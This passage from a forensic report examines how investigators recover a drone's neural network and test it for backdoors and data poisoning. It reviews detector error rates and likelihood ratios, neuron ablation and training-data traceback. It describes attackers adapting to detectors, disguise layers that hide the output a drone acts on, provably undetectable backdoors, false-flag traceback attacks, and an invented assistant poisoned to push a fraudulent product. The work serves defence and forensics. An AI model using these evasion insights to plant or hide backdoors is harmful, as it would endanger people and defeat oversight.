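2. It compares the network's structure and code with a library of public networks. The closest match is YOLOv5, an object detector, with a similarity of 0.82 for structure and 0.98 for code.
3. It lists the differences. The drone's version has three changed functions and eight new ones, along with nine new classes, which in programming are bundles of related code.
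4. It applies these changes to an ordinary copy of YOLOv5 on the investigator's computer and loads the drone's weights.

The rebuilt network detected objects as accurately as the original. Oygenblik and colleagues then used its gradients to create adversarial images, 82.3% of which fooled it. They did not scan it for backdoors.

ZEN was tested on 21 networks, seven public and 14 customised, including language models. It matched all 21 to the right public network and got them running, even though one had changes to 83% of its functions. The recovered networks performed the same as the originals or nearly so, although for three language models the only check was reading the text to see that it looked reasonable. Converting the recovered networks to ONNX, a common exchange format, worked for only one of the 14 customised networks.

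All 14 were based on a network in ZEN's library, so the perfect score doesn't show how well ZEN would work on a drone whose network isn't based on one in the library. ZEN also doesn't compare weight values when matching networks. If it matches a drone to YOLOv5, the two share a design and code, but the owner may have trained the drone's weights from scratch. To find out, the investigator has to correlate the weights with those of the public network.

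The 58,712 functions that ZEN sets aside may matter as well, because in a logic-based attack they could include the attacker's check for the victim.

ZEN needs an intact copy of the memory. It works only with Python programs, so it can't yet handle a drone that runs its network as compiled C++ code.

### When values from three layers arrive mixed

If neither tool works, the investigator may still be able to watch values change in memory. Schneider and Breitinger studied this grey-box case, with values from three neighbouring layers mixed together. They assume the investigator can read each memory cell as a number and tell roughly whether it belongs to an early or a late layer.

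Mixing affects their two tests differently. The test for whether a network learned a particular class still worked well, because it compares each neuron with its own overall mean, so the neuron's layer doesn't matter. Schneider and Breitinger add that looking at neurons with large means is generally enough, and that these tend to come after batch normalisation.

The test for a class missing from the investigator's pictures became much noisier. It treats low neuron means as a sign that a class is missing, but the sums that a convolutional layer computes before normalisation often average close to zero or below it. If many of these values had means below the test's threshold for every set of pictures, the test would report a missing class even if the collection were complete. The investigator could try to remove these values first, but Schneider and Breitinger found that the ranges for different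 layers overlap. They discuss these effects without giving detailed figures.

Mixing can also distort activation clustering, because the distance between two pictures depends on the size of the values. If one layer's values are ten times as large as another's, their squared differences count a hundred times as much, which can hide a group of poisoned pictures that is visible only in the other layer.

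### Layers added as a disguise

An attacker can also hide which of the network's values the drone acts on. In Schneider and Breitinger's football example, the drone could take its decision from an earlier layer, while the disguise layers after it sort every person into "referee" or "player". An investigator who assumes that the drone acts on the last layer's output would see a harmless classifier.

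This would defeat any method that relies on the output. Neural Cleanse would search for triggers that change the decoy's answer, and fingerprint images would test the wrong scores. Interpreting neurons by their top-activating images avoids the problem, because the neurons that respond to the victim's number must still be active somewhere before the drone decides.

AiP would rebuild the disguise layers along with the rest of the network, so the investigator still has to find out which values the control software reads. If they can recover the software's code, they can trace this directly. Otherwise, they can secure the drone on a test bench, show it pictures, and record when the release mechanism opens. If it opens while the supposed output is "player", the drone is using a different output.

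### What to preserve

The investigator should hash the stored files, the memory copies and the recovered weights as soon as they have them. The hash of a memory copy can later show whether the copy has changed, but not whether it matched the drone's memory exactly, because that memory was changing while the tool read it. A second examiner can repeat the recovery and compare hashes to check that they get the same weights.

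They should also record the versions of the operating system, Python, the framework and the graphics driver. The memory layout can change between framework versions, and the same Python source can compile to different code in different Python versions.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Before a picture reaches the network, other software may crop it, shrink it and rescale its brightness. The edge filter in the first section gave a sum of 2.4 for brightness values between 0 and 1. If the investigator feeds it the same patch on the common scale from 0 to 255, the sum is 612, and all later activations may be wrong too. Swapping the red and blue channels is harder to notice, but would turn a red jacket blue in the network's input. AiP can help because it also recovers the memory area that holds the network's input, which shows the input's size and colour format.

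A custody record lists who had the drone and each copy, when they had them, and what they did with them. It should include any changes the investigator made, such as stopping the running program by copying the graphics memory.

Even careful preservation may leave doubt about whether the recovered network is the one that caused the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that links a system's behaviour to the exact version and settings that produced it. If the drone had logged a hash of its weights each time it released a parcel, the investigator could compare that hash with the recovered network's. The EU's AI Act, which applies in stages, requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems but doesn't define this kind of attestation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow for preserving and examining such evidence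 as an initial framework that still needs testing in real investigations.

If the drone still works after its memory has been copied, the investigator can also check the recovered network against it. They show both the same pictures and compare the results for each picture, since two different networks can have the same overall accuracy. If the drone keeps learning, they should switch learning off first or use only a few pictures, because the test could change its network.

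## What a clean result is worth

Suppose the investigator has recovered the drone's network, run several tests on it and found nothing. The owner's lawyer argues that the network is therefore untampered. That conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The investigator's pictures covered whatever the attacker taught the network to react to.
2. The method suits the kind of tampering.
3. The tampering left a distinct trace inside the network.
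4. The attacker did not prepare for the test.

### How each premise can fail

The pictures are inadequate if, for example, the owner trained the drone to drop its parcel on anyone under a yellow umbrella, but the investigator photographed people only in dry weather.

An investigator can also miss tampering by looking in the wrong place, for example by searching the training images when the owner edited the weights directly. For such cases, Abbasi and colleagues recommend checking where the model file came from and auditing its weights. But comparing the weights with the maker's may miss the tampering if the attacker changed the architecture instead. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors placed in a malicious activation function or pooling layer.

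Some backdoors leave no distinct trace even though nobody tried to hide them. Yu and colleagues plotted the activations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images in several backdoored networks. When the trigger was a translucent overlay, the two groups were separate in a ResNet18 network but overlapped in a GoogLeNet network. The plots reduce hundreds of activations to two dimensions, so some difference may remain, but a method that looks for two clear groups could easily miss it.

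Attackers who anticipate activation tests have weakened the traces those tests rely on. If the drone's owner knew which published test the local laboratory uses, a clean result may show only that he prepared for it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and found that only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Investigators can list the pictures and methods they used, but they usually can't find out what the attacker knew.

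### What a theorem leaves open

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Testing the drone can still be useful, because the proof for an examiner who can read all the weights covers only two simple learning methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover a deep convolutional network like the drone's. A separate proof applies to any classifier, but only if the examiner has black-box access.

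The theorem also shows what a skilled attacker could do rather than what attackers usually do. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect that attackers who poison training data "likely fail to be undetectable", citing spectral signatures as the reason. An owner who relabelled some photographs at home is this kind of attacker.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an owner can hide. The proof covers backdoors that enter a network only through the labels of poisoned examples. These examples teach the network to distinguish inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. An examiner who has equally many labelled examples of the same kind can train a network in the same way, and it will learn the distinction equally well. Suppose the backdoor fails on 5% of pictures with the trigger and fires on 1% of the others, and one picture in ten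 contains the trigger. The examiner's network should then misjudge about 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% of pictures.

However, the drone's investigator probably has no pictures known to contain the trigger. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger from such examples, and it gives no method for discovering that a backdoor exists. The experiments were also on language models, although the proof doesn't depend on the type of network.

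### How results change with the setting

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four architectures and three image datasets. The largest dataset, ImageNet-1K, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the defences they tested clean the training data or repair the network, so they mainly measured how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

The benchmark team also tested Neural Cleanse, BAN and Unicorn, another trigger-reconstruction method. These methods detected patch backdoors in several architectures but missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. BAN had detected 290 of 300 backdoored networks in its developers' tests, but none of the attacks in those tests kept the correct labels. Four members of the benchmark team also developed BAN, which makes its failure here more credible.

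The share of poisoned images also matters. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes detection as hardest when the share is just large enough to produce an effective backdoor. But a method can also fail when the share is large. Abad and colleagues used spectral signatures on CIFAR-100 and measured how often the trigger still worked, averaged over attacks and architectures.

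| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate after the defence |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41.4% |
| 1% | 63.5% |
| 5% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 95.3% |

Part of this rise probably reflects stronger backdoors, since the network was trained on more poisoned images. But 1% of CIFAR-100 is 500 images, the size of a whole class. If the attacker relabels that many images as one class, about half of the class is poisoned, and spectral signatures can no longer identify which half is poisoned.

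Architecture can matter just as much. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer.

The largest differences appeared between image collections. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence, Metasift, removed the backdoors while preserving accuracy. The others left the backdoors working, ruined the network's accuracy or failed to finish. Yet more than 73% of the defences in the review relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for evaluation, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K.

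Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates what some defences can do. An investigator has a similar problem, because tuning a method requires networks whose history they already know. Results can also vary between runs. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

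### How much a clean result should change the investigator's mind

The value of a clean result depends on how often a method misses a backdoor and how often it passes a clean network. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. At a ratio of 1, a clean result provides no information about whether the network has a backdoor, and at a ratio near 0, it is strong evidence against one.

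The next table uses results from Yu and colleagues' test of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. DF-TND measures how easily small changes to an image alter the network's classification, and BARBIE examines the later layers. The last column assumes that the investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance of a backdoor.

| Method | Backdoored networks missed | Clean networks passed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
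|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 77.6% | 89.5% | 0.87 | 46% |
| Neural Cleanse | 41.7% | 86.2% | 0.48 | 33% |
| BARBIE | 12.2% | 41.0% | 0.30 | 23% |
| DFBScanner | 2.8% | 99.0% | 0.03 | 3% |

A clean result from DF-TND barely changes the probability that a network has been tampered with. BARBIE wrongly flags more than half of the clean networks, so its alarms are weak evidence of tampering. But a clean result from BARBIE is better evidence that a network is clean than a clean result from Neural Cleanse.

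DFBScanner's 3% figure comes from its inventors, who calibrated the scanner on similar networks. They also poisoned 10% of the training images for most of the backdoors. The figure therefore applies only to backdoors like those in the test, and an investigator who suspects a different kind can't use it.

Benchmarks may also leave out weak backdoors. In their main comparison of methods for finding poisoned images, Yang and colleagues included only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time. This would exclude a backdoor that makes a drone drop its parcel on one in five of its intended victims, although such a backdoor is still dangerous.

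### From small pictures to large models and object detectors

Most of these figures come from networks that classify small images. Scans of the weights work less well on large networks because, as Reese and colleagues explain, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant there. A clean result for a large model may therefore mean only that the trace is too faint to detect.

The drone that films football first uses an object detector to draw boxes around people, and an attacker could tamper with that detector instead of the classifier. Methods such as Neural Cleanse are harder to apply to detectors because they assume one label per picture, whereas a detector returns many boxes, each with its own label.

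Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested backdoors that affect a whole scene. A single trigger makes the detector mislabel every object, overlook objects or report objects that don't exist. They trained 216 backdoored and 72 clean detectors, using the YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN architectures. The football drone also uses Faster R-CNN.

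ODSCAN, a method that reconstructs triggers for object detectors, classified all 288 detectors as clean. It searches for a local patch that makes a detector classify one particular kind of object as another, and these backdoors don't work that way. A clean result from ODSCAN has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 here, so it provides no evidence about whether a detector is backdoored. Another method, MIA, compares the two stages of detectors such as Faster R-CNN, so it can't examine YOLOv5. Depending on the attack and the images, it found between 0% and 89% of the backdoored detectors and wrongly flagged up to 67% of the clean ones.

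Wang and colleagues' own method, DistScan, counts how many provisional boxes a detector assigns to each class before it discards duplicates, and compares these counts with how often each class occurred in training. DistScan classified 97% of the detectors correctly, but Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on those same detectors. In 18 further settings, its average AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. An AUC of 0.87 means that DistScan still ranks a clean detector as more suspicious than a backdoored one about 13% of the time.

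### Whether several tests miss the same backdoors

Defenders reply that an attacker has to evade every test at once. Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough and recommend defences at every stage of a model's supply chain. Abad and colleagues' examples partly support this. One attack is hard to see in the pictures but shows up in the activations, while another is visible in the pictures but hard to detect in the activations. They also mention a third that is hard to detect in the pictures, the activations and the weights.

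How much a second test adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of backdoors. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they miss the same backdoors, together they still miss 10%, so the second test adds nothing.

Errors can coincide because some triggers are hard for both tests. Suppose half of all backdoors use patches, which each test misses 2% of the time, and half use a subtler trigger, which each misses 80% of the time. Each test then misses 41% overall. Multiplying 41% by 41% suggests that both miss about 17%, but the true figure is

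0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.8² ≈ 32%

even if the tests' errors are independent for each kind of trigger.

*RPP* (2026), which introduces its own detector, tests earlier methods for finding poisoned images against ten attacks. ASSET trains a network to respond differently to poisoned and genuine images. MSPC multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same. The table shows the share of poisoned images that four of the methods caught in three of the attacks.

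| Method | Patch (BadNets) | Slight warping (WaNet) | Correct labels kept (Narcissus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 23.1% | 9.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 59.6% | 12.1% |
| ASSET | 89.9% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| MSPC | 92.2% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

Clustering and spectral signatures both look for unusual groups of activations within a class, and they tend to fail on the same attacks. Across all ten attacks, the shares they caught have a correlation of 0.87, compared with −0.21 for clustering and ASSET. Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but these results suggest that an investigator who has already used clustering would learn more from ASSET than from spectral signatures.

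Adding tests also adds false alarms. In the patch attack, clustering wrongly flagged 2.8% of the genuine images and ASSET flagged 17.8%. An investigator who counts an image as suspicious if either method flags it would wrongly flag between 17.8% and 20.6%.

The tests may differ, but they all examine the same recovered network and often use the same pictures. If the investigator recovered a clean version that was not running at the time of the incident, every test may correctly show that it is clean.

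### What an examiner can write

"The network is untampered" claims more than these tests can support. "There is no evidence of tampering" is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the examiner had run no tests. A useful statement names the network, the pictures, the methods and their measured error rates, and limits the conclusion to the kinds of tampering that those methods can detect. With invented figures, it might read:

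The examiner ran Neural Cleanse and BAN on the network they recovered from the drone, using 300 pictures of helipads, car parks and people. Neither method indicated a backdoor. In a trial on 60 comparable networks with patch backdoors and 60 clean ones, both methods missed the backdoor in 4 networks, and at least one method wrongly flagged 3 clean networks. The result makes a patch backdoor substantially less likely, but it does not rule out other kinds of trigger, a learned reaction to something absent from the pictures, or tampering by someone who prepared for these tests.

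## From a finding about the network to a conclusion about the incident

Suppose instead that the tests find a neuron in the drone's network that responds strongly to a blue badge and raises the score for "helipad", and that the person hit by the parcel was wearing such a badge. Before concluding that the owner used the drone to attack the victim, the investigator has to establish five claims.

| Claim | What activations can show | Other evidence needed |
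|---|---|---|
| The recovered network was running | Whether it reproduces the scores the drone logged | Hashes, software logs, custody records |
| It had the suspicious response | Which pictures activate the neuron, and how strongly | Reference networks, training images |
| The incident frame evoked the response | The neuron's activation on that frame | The stored frame and its time stamp |
| The response made the drone release the parcel | Whether the label changes when the neuron is switched off | Control code, flight logs, the release mechanism |
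| Someone intended this | Very little | Training records, edit histories, messages, testimony |

The conclusion is less certain than any of the five claims. If the investigator is 90% sure of the first claim, and 90% sure of each later one assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Most of the methods described so far concern the second claim, and proving it beyond doubt would raise the probability only to 66%.

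### Replaying the incident frame

The investigator can run the stored frame through the recovered network, using the drone's own preprocessing, and read the label and the badge neuron's activation. If the drone logged a probability of 0.973 for "helipad" and the replay also gives 0.973, the match supports the claim that the drone was running the recovered network. Matches on a hundred different frames would support it much more strongly. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the drone may have stored a compressed copy of the frame, or the investigator may have cropped it differently.

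A counterfactual version of the frame, with the badge erased, shows whether the badge affected the label. This test needs only the network's outputs.

If no frame survives, new photographs of the scene are the next best evidence. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest photographing the signs near a car crash and showing a jury that the recovered network misreads one of them. That would show that the sign could have caused the crash. To show that it probably did, the investigator would also need to know what the car's camera recorded as the car approached the sign, since distance, light and angle affect whether a trigger works.

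### Following the frame through the layers

The label alone doesn't show how the network arrived at it. For each layer, the investigator can find the labelled pictures whose activations are closest to the frame's and note their most common label. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) introduced a method that makes this comparison with the training data at every layer, to check whether those data support the network's answer.

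A picture of a person wearing a trigger may have mostly people as neighbours in the early layers and mostly helipads in the later ones, but the neighbours of ordinary pictures can change too. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) compared the network's label with that of the single nearest training picture. Agreement rose from layer to layer, and in the last layer it approached 100% for handwritten digits and 90% for CIFAR-10. Disagreement in an early layer is therefore normal, and even in the last layer it occurs for about one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures.

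*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) allows for this by first measuring how often the neighbours' label changes between consecutive layers for ordinary pictures. If the label changes with probability *p* at a given step, the method adds ln(1 − p) to a new picture's score when the label stays the same at that step and ln(p) when it changes. Both values are negative, and the rarer a change is, the more it lowers the score.

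Suppose a network has five layers, and the probabilities that a picture's neighbours change class at the four steps between them are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. A picture of a helipad whose neighbours are helipads in every layer scores −0.40. A picture whose neighbours change class only at the first step scores −1.79, which isn't very unusual. If the incident frame's neighbours are people in the first three layers and helipads in the last two, it scores −3.34.

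Jin and colleagues tested this on four backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. The AUC for distinguishing backdoor images from ordinary ones was between 0.95 and 0.999, and for adversarial images it was between 0.85 and 0.999. The test could hardly tell backdoor images from adversarial ones, because the two behaved so similarly across the layers. A low score therefore suggests that something in the frame misled the network, but it doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with the network.

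The test could miss enhancement tampering. If the owner trained the drone on photographs of the victim labelled "helipad", people and helipads may still form separate groups of activations in the last hidden layer. The frame's neighbours would then be images of people in every layer, so its score would look normal.

### Telling a trigger from an adversarial sticker

Jin and colleagues found a better way to tell adversarial images from backdoor images. They made 100 copies of a network and added random noise to the weights of each. A little noise changed the labels of many adversarial images, which tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes. Backdoor images tend to lie far from the boundary, so they kept their labels even when the noise was strong enough to change the labels of most ordinary pictures.

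The investigator can therefore test the incident frame at both noise levels. Across the four networks, the AUC for distinguishing adversarial images from ordinary ones was 0.85 to 0.98 with weak noise, and the AUC for backdoor images was 0.81 to 0.97 with strong noise. Jin and colleagues also found that smoothing a picture or reducing its number of colours often undoes an adversarial change but rarely affects a trigger. An investigator with black-box access can try that too.

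These results may not apply to a sticker. The adversarial images in the experiments came from an attack that makes the smallest possible change to one picture. An adversarial sticker has to work from several distances and in different light, so whoever prints it will look for a pattern that survives such changes. That pattern may also survive noise and smoothing, and the investigator could mistake it for a trigger.

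The maker's original network can serve as a reference. If it also labels the frame "helipad", tampering isn't needed to explain the mistake. If only the drone's network does, a backdoor becomes more likely, but the attacker may have designed the sticker for that network after the owner retrained it for innocent reasons. The investigator can repeat the owner's claimed retraining several times and show the frame to the resulting networks. If none misreads it, either the owner's account is incomplete or the sticker works only on the drone's exact weights.

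How well newer activation tests detect adversarial images also depends heavily on the attack. In the master's thesis *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Rezaei (2026) measures how much of an image's activation lies in the 100 directions to which a layer's weights respond most weakly. In one network, with the threshold set to wrongly flag about 1% of clean images, the test caught about 75% of images from one attack, 14% from another, and only about 1% from each of two more. An investigator who finds nothing unusual with this test can't rule out an adversarial image.

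### Switching the suspect neuron off

To find out whether the badge neuron made the network choose "helipad", the investigator can change its activation while leaving the frame's other activations unchanged. The figures in this example are invented. The badge neuron's activation is normally about 0.1, and its weight to the "helipad" score is 1.5. On the incident frame its activation is 3.0, so it contributes 4.5 to the score, and everything else contributes 1.0.

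| Picture and change | Score for "helipad" | Score for "person" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident frame, unchanged | 5.50 | 4.00 | Helipad |
| Incident frame, badge neuron set to 0.1 | 1.15 | 4.00 | **Person** |
| Incident frame, another active neuron set to its normal value | 5.30 | 3.80 | Helipad |
| Same person without the badge, unchanged | 1.15 | 4.00 | Person |
| Same person without the badge, badge neuron set to 3.0 | 5.50 | 4.00 | **Helipad** |
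| Real helipad, badge neuron set to 0.1 | 6.20 | 0.50 | Helipad |

The second row shows that the network wouldn't have labelled this frame "helipad" without the neuron's high activation. The fifth row shows that this activation is enough to produce the label for an ordinary picture of the same person. Changing another neuron has little effect, so the result isn't due to just any interference with the network. Pictures of real helipads keep their label, so the neuron isn't part of how the network normally recognises them.

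Setting a neuron to its normal value is usually safer than setting it to zero. If the neuron never outputs zero on real pictures, a zero could disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the badge.

Testing one neuron at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose two badge neurons each add 3.5 to the "helipad" score, and everything else adds 1.0. The score is 8.0, and switching off either neuron leaves 4.5, which still exceeds the 4.0 for "person". The label changes only when both are switched off. The investigator should therefore test groups of neurons, but has to choose the groups before seeing the result, because some combination of the 512 neurons will change almost any label.

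These tests require an investigator to change the network's activations as well as read them. The investigator can do this on a recovered copy of the network, but not by watching the memory of a seized drone.

They also can't show that someone tampered with the network. An adversarial sticker works through activations too, so switching off the neurons that respond to it would correct the label even in an untouched network. Checking which neurons are involved may help. If the frame mainly activates neurons that the network also uses for real helipads, an adversarial image is a plausible explanation. A separate neuron for the badge fits a backdoor better. But this is weak evidence, because a backdoor can share neurons with normal classification.

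### From the label to the release

Changing the label shows what the network did, but the control code determines which labels open the latch and whether the drone needs several in a row. If it needs three, the investigator has to replay at least three frames. The flight log shows the order of events. If the latch opened 0.2 seconds before the network first labelled a frame "helipad", the label can't have caused the release.

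Baggili and Behzadan list the condition of sensors and actuators, such as motors and latches, as evidence to collect. They also list authentication logs, which could show that someone logged in and sent a release command.

If the drone still works, the investigator can test the whole sequence on a bench by feeding the drone the incident frames twice, once with the network unchanged and once with the badge neuron held at its normal value. If the latch opens only when the network is unchanged, the neuron's response is enough to cause a release under those conditions. The bench test may not reproduce everything that mattered in flight, such as altitude readings and the weight of the parcel.

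### Tracing the mistake back to training images

If the training images are still available, the investigator can trace the network's response to the frame back to the images that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that starts with one misclassified picture, the network and the complete training set. The method removes training images that did not contribute to the mistake until only those responsible remain.

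Judging images one at a time works badly, because a backdoor depends on many poisoned images and each contributes little. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a given answer. On CIFAR-10, both precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images found) were below 69%. Their own method judges images in groups:

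1. For every training image, compute the gradient that would push the final layer towards giving all classes the same probability, as if it had learned nothing from that image.
2. Split the images into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Retrain the network briefly so that it becomes undecided about one cluster but still classifies the other images correctly. This approximates a network that never saw the cluster.
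4. Show the retrained network the misclassified picture. If it is at least as confident of the wrong label as before, the cluster is innocent and drops out.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until no more can drop out.

Suppose the drone's network gives the incident frame a 90% probability of being a helipad. If it unlearns a cluster of ponds and car parks, the probability rises to 93%, so those images didn't cause the prediction. If it instead unlearns a cluster that contains photographs of people with badges, the probability falls to 4%. The next round keeps that cluster and splits it further.

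Activations enter the method in the first step. For the weight between penultimate neuron *j* and class *c*, the gradient is

(p_c − 1/C) · a_j

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class *c*, *C* is the number of classes and a_j is the neuron's activation. If the network is almost certain that two images belong to the same class, the first factor is nearly the same for both, so their gradients differ only if their activations do. Shan and colleagues report that their method works against TaCT, an attack that makes the activations of poisoned and genuine images hard to separate. They credit this to the gradients. According to the formula, though, either the network's confidence must have differed between the two groups or their activations still differed somewhat.

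The results below are averages over 1,000 misclassified pictures per row.

| Attack | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Patch | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Optimised patch | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Real eyeglasses as trigger | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Correct labels, no trigger (Bullseye Polytope) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Correct labels, no trigger (Witches' Brew) | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |

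In the first row, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean images. In the eyeglasses attack, the poisoned images it missed contributed little to the attack. Removing only those images from the training set lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned images chosen at random lowered it by 1.02%.

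The method also helps distinguish mistakes caused by poisoning from other mistakes. Misclassifications of adversarial images and ordinary errors depend on fine details of the network, so unlearning either cluster should disturb them. If the method eliminates neither cluster in the first round, it reports that poisoning wasn't the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 adversarial images and 500 ordinary errors and got no false alarms. However, none of the adversarial images came from an attack designed for printed stickers.

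Attackers who knew the method could weaken it only slightly. In one test, they added 10,000 extra training images to blur the boundary between poisoned and genuine ones. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, and the attack success rate fell to 21%. According to the paper's overview, no countermeasure reduced precision by as much as 4%, but this one reduced it by 5.7 percentage points.

Later work found more serious weaknesses. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied training data from several contributors and tried to identify the responsible contributor rather than the individual images. They point out that a network briefly retrained to forget images differs from one that never saw them, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. Unlearning one contributor at a time also fails if two contributors supply the same poisoned images, because removing either set leaves the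 other in place. UTrace compares the gradient of the misclassified picture with the gradients of each contributor's most relevant images. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) extended traceback to networks that many devices train together without sharing their data.

For the drone, traceback could in principle expose enhancement tampering, since it doesn't need a trigger. But if the owner has removed images from the training set, traceback can't find them and might wrongly report an ordinary error. The investigator can check for missing images by training new networks on the set the owner supplied. If none of them learns to respond to the badge, the set is probably incomplete, or someone edited the weights directly.

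Finding the images also doesn't show who added them. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone constructs a misclassified picture that makes the method trace the attack to an innocent supplier. They say nobody should assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from and a person to confirm the result. Baggili and Behzadan similarly recommend obtaining the dataset's modification history. Three hundred photographs of the victim labelled "helipad" would be hard to explain as an accident, but if they came from a shared account, the investigator would still need to find out who uploaded them.

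### What a positive finding does to the odds

The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose a test flags 90% of tampered networks and 5% of clean ones. The ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a positive result is 18 times as likely from a tampered network as from a clean one.

The probability of tampering also depends on what the other evidence suggested before the test. Odds make this easy to calculate:

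odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If only 1 in 100 such drones has been tampered with, the odds of tampering before the test are 1 to 99. A positive result raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. Counting drones gives the same answer. Of 10,000 drones, 100 have been tampered with, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 90 of the 585 flagged drones, or about 15%, have been tampered with.

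If tampering was as likely as not before the test, perhaps because the owner had threatened the victim, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95%.

The same finding therefore leaves tampering unlikely in one case and very likely in the other. An examiner who reports "a 5% chance that the network is clean" has mistaken the false-alarm rate for that probability. It is better to report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. The examiner should also avoid counting that evidence twice. If they lowered the threshold because they had heard about the threat, the threat has already affected the test result, and it is counted again when the court includes it in the starting odds.

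### Why published accuracies rarely supply the ratio

Many studies report a single accuracy figure, which doesn't determine the ratio. Suppose a test is 95% accurate on equal numbers of tampered and clean networks. It may detect every tampered network and flag 10% of the clean ones, which gives a ratio of 10. Or it may detect 92% of the tampered networks and flag 2% of the clean ones, which gives a ratio of 46. An AUC doesn't determine the ratio either, because it averages over all thresholds and the investigator has used only one.

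Studies that do report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate often test too few clean networks to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. BAN raised no false alarms in its developers' tests, which would make the ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate infinite. But those results are also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 5%, which would lower the ratio to about 19.

The ratio also varies with the attack. In Rezaei's experiment, the false-alarm rate was about 1% throughout, so the ratios for the four attacks were roughly 75, 14, 1.2 and 1.1. An investigator who doesn't know which attack to expect has to average the detection rates, weighted by how likely each attack is, and there may be no data on those likelihoods. Quoting only the ratio of 75 would greatly overstate the evidence.

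A study's set of clean networks may also leave out networks with innocent updates or bad shortcuts. If it does, the study probably understates the false-alarm rate and overstates the ratio.

Finally, a ratio based on a threshold ignores how far the result exceeded it. If a test flags networks with scores above 2, a score of 2.1 is usually weaker evidence than a score of 9, although both count as positive. To account for this, researchers would have to compare how common each score is among tampered and clean networks, which requires many more networks than estimating two rates.

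### Access and the strength of conclusions

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun published a process model that ties what an investigator may conclude to what they can examine. The model is a grid of four phases (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) and three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access, which in their model includes the training data, can give a detailed causal account that others can reproduce. With grey-box access, they can reconstruct part of what happened and estimate probable causes. With black-box access, they can describe how the system behaves but have little basis for explaining why.

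Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider links the behaviour to poisoned training examples, and the report rates this claim as high-confidence. The firm, which has only logs and documents, shows that a suspicious document the assistant retrieved doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own. This supports a medium-confidence account of how the system was deployed. The regulator sees only outputs from a model that has since changed, so it can draw only low-confidence conclusions.

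They add that even white-box methods, including studying activations, can indicate a cause but do not automatically prove it. Results for large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce.

Grading each claim separately suits the drone well, but access is only a rough guide to the grade. An investigator who has recovered the drone's weights but not its training images falls between two columns of the grid, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge can happen. Access to every activation also doesn't make a test reliable if nobody knows its false-alarm rate. A black-box bench test could still be strong evidence for the fourth claim if the latch opens every time the drone is shown the incident frames.

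Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that people affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that best explains it. The victim's lawyers may have only a video of the incident, while the owner has the training images and a reason to delete them.

### What courts and regulators require

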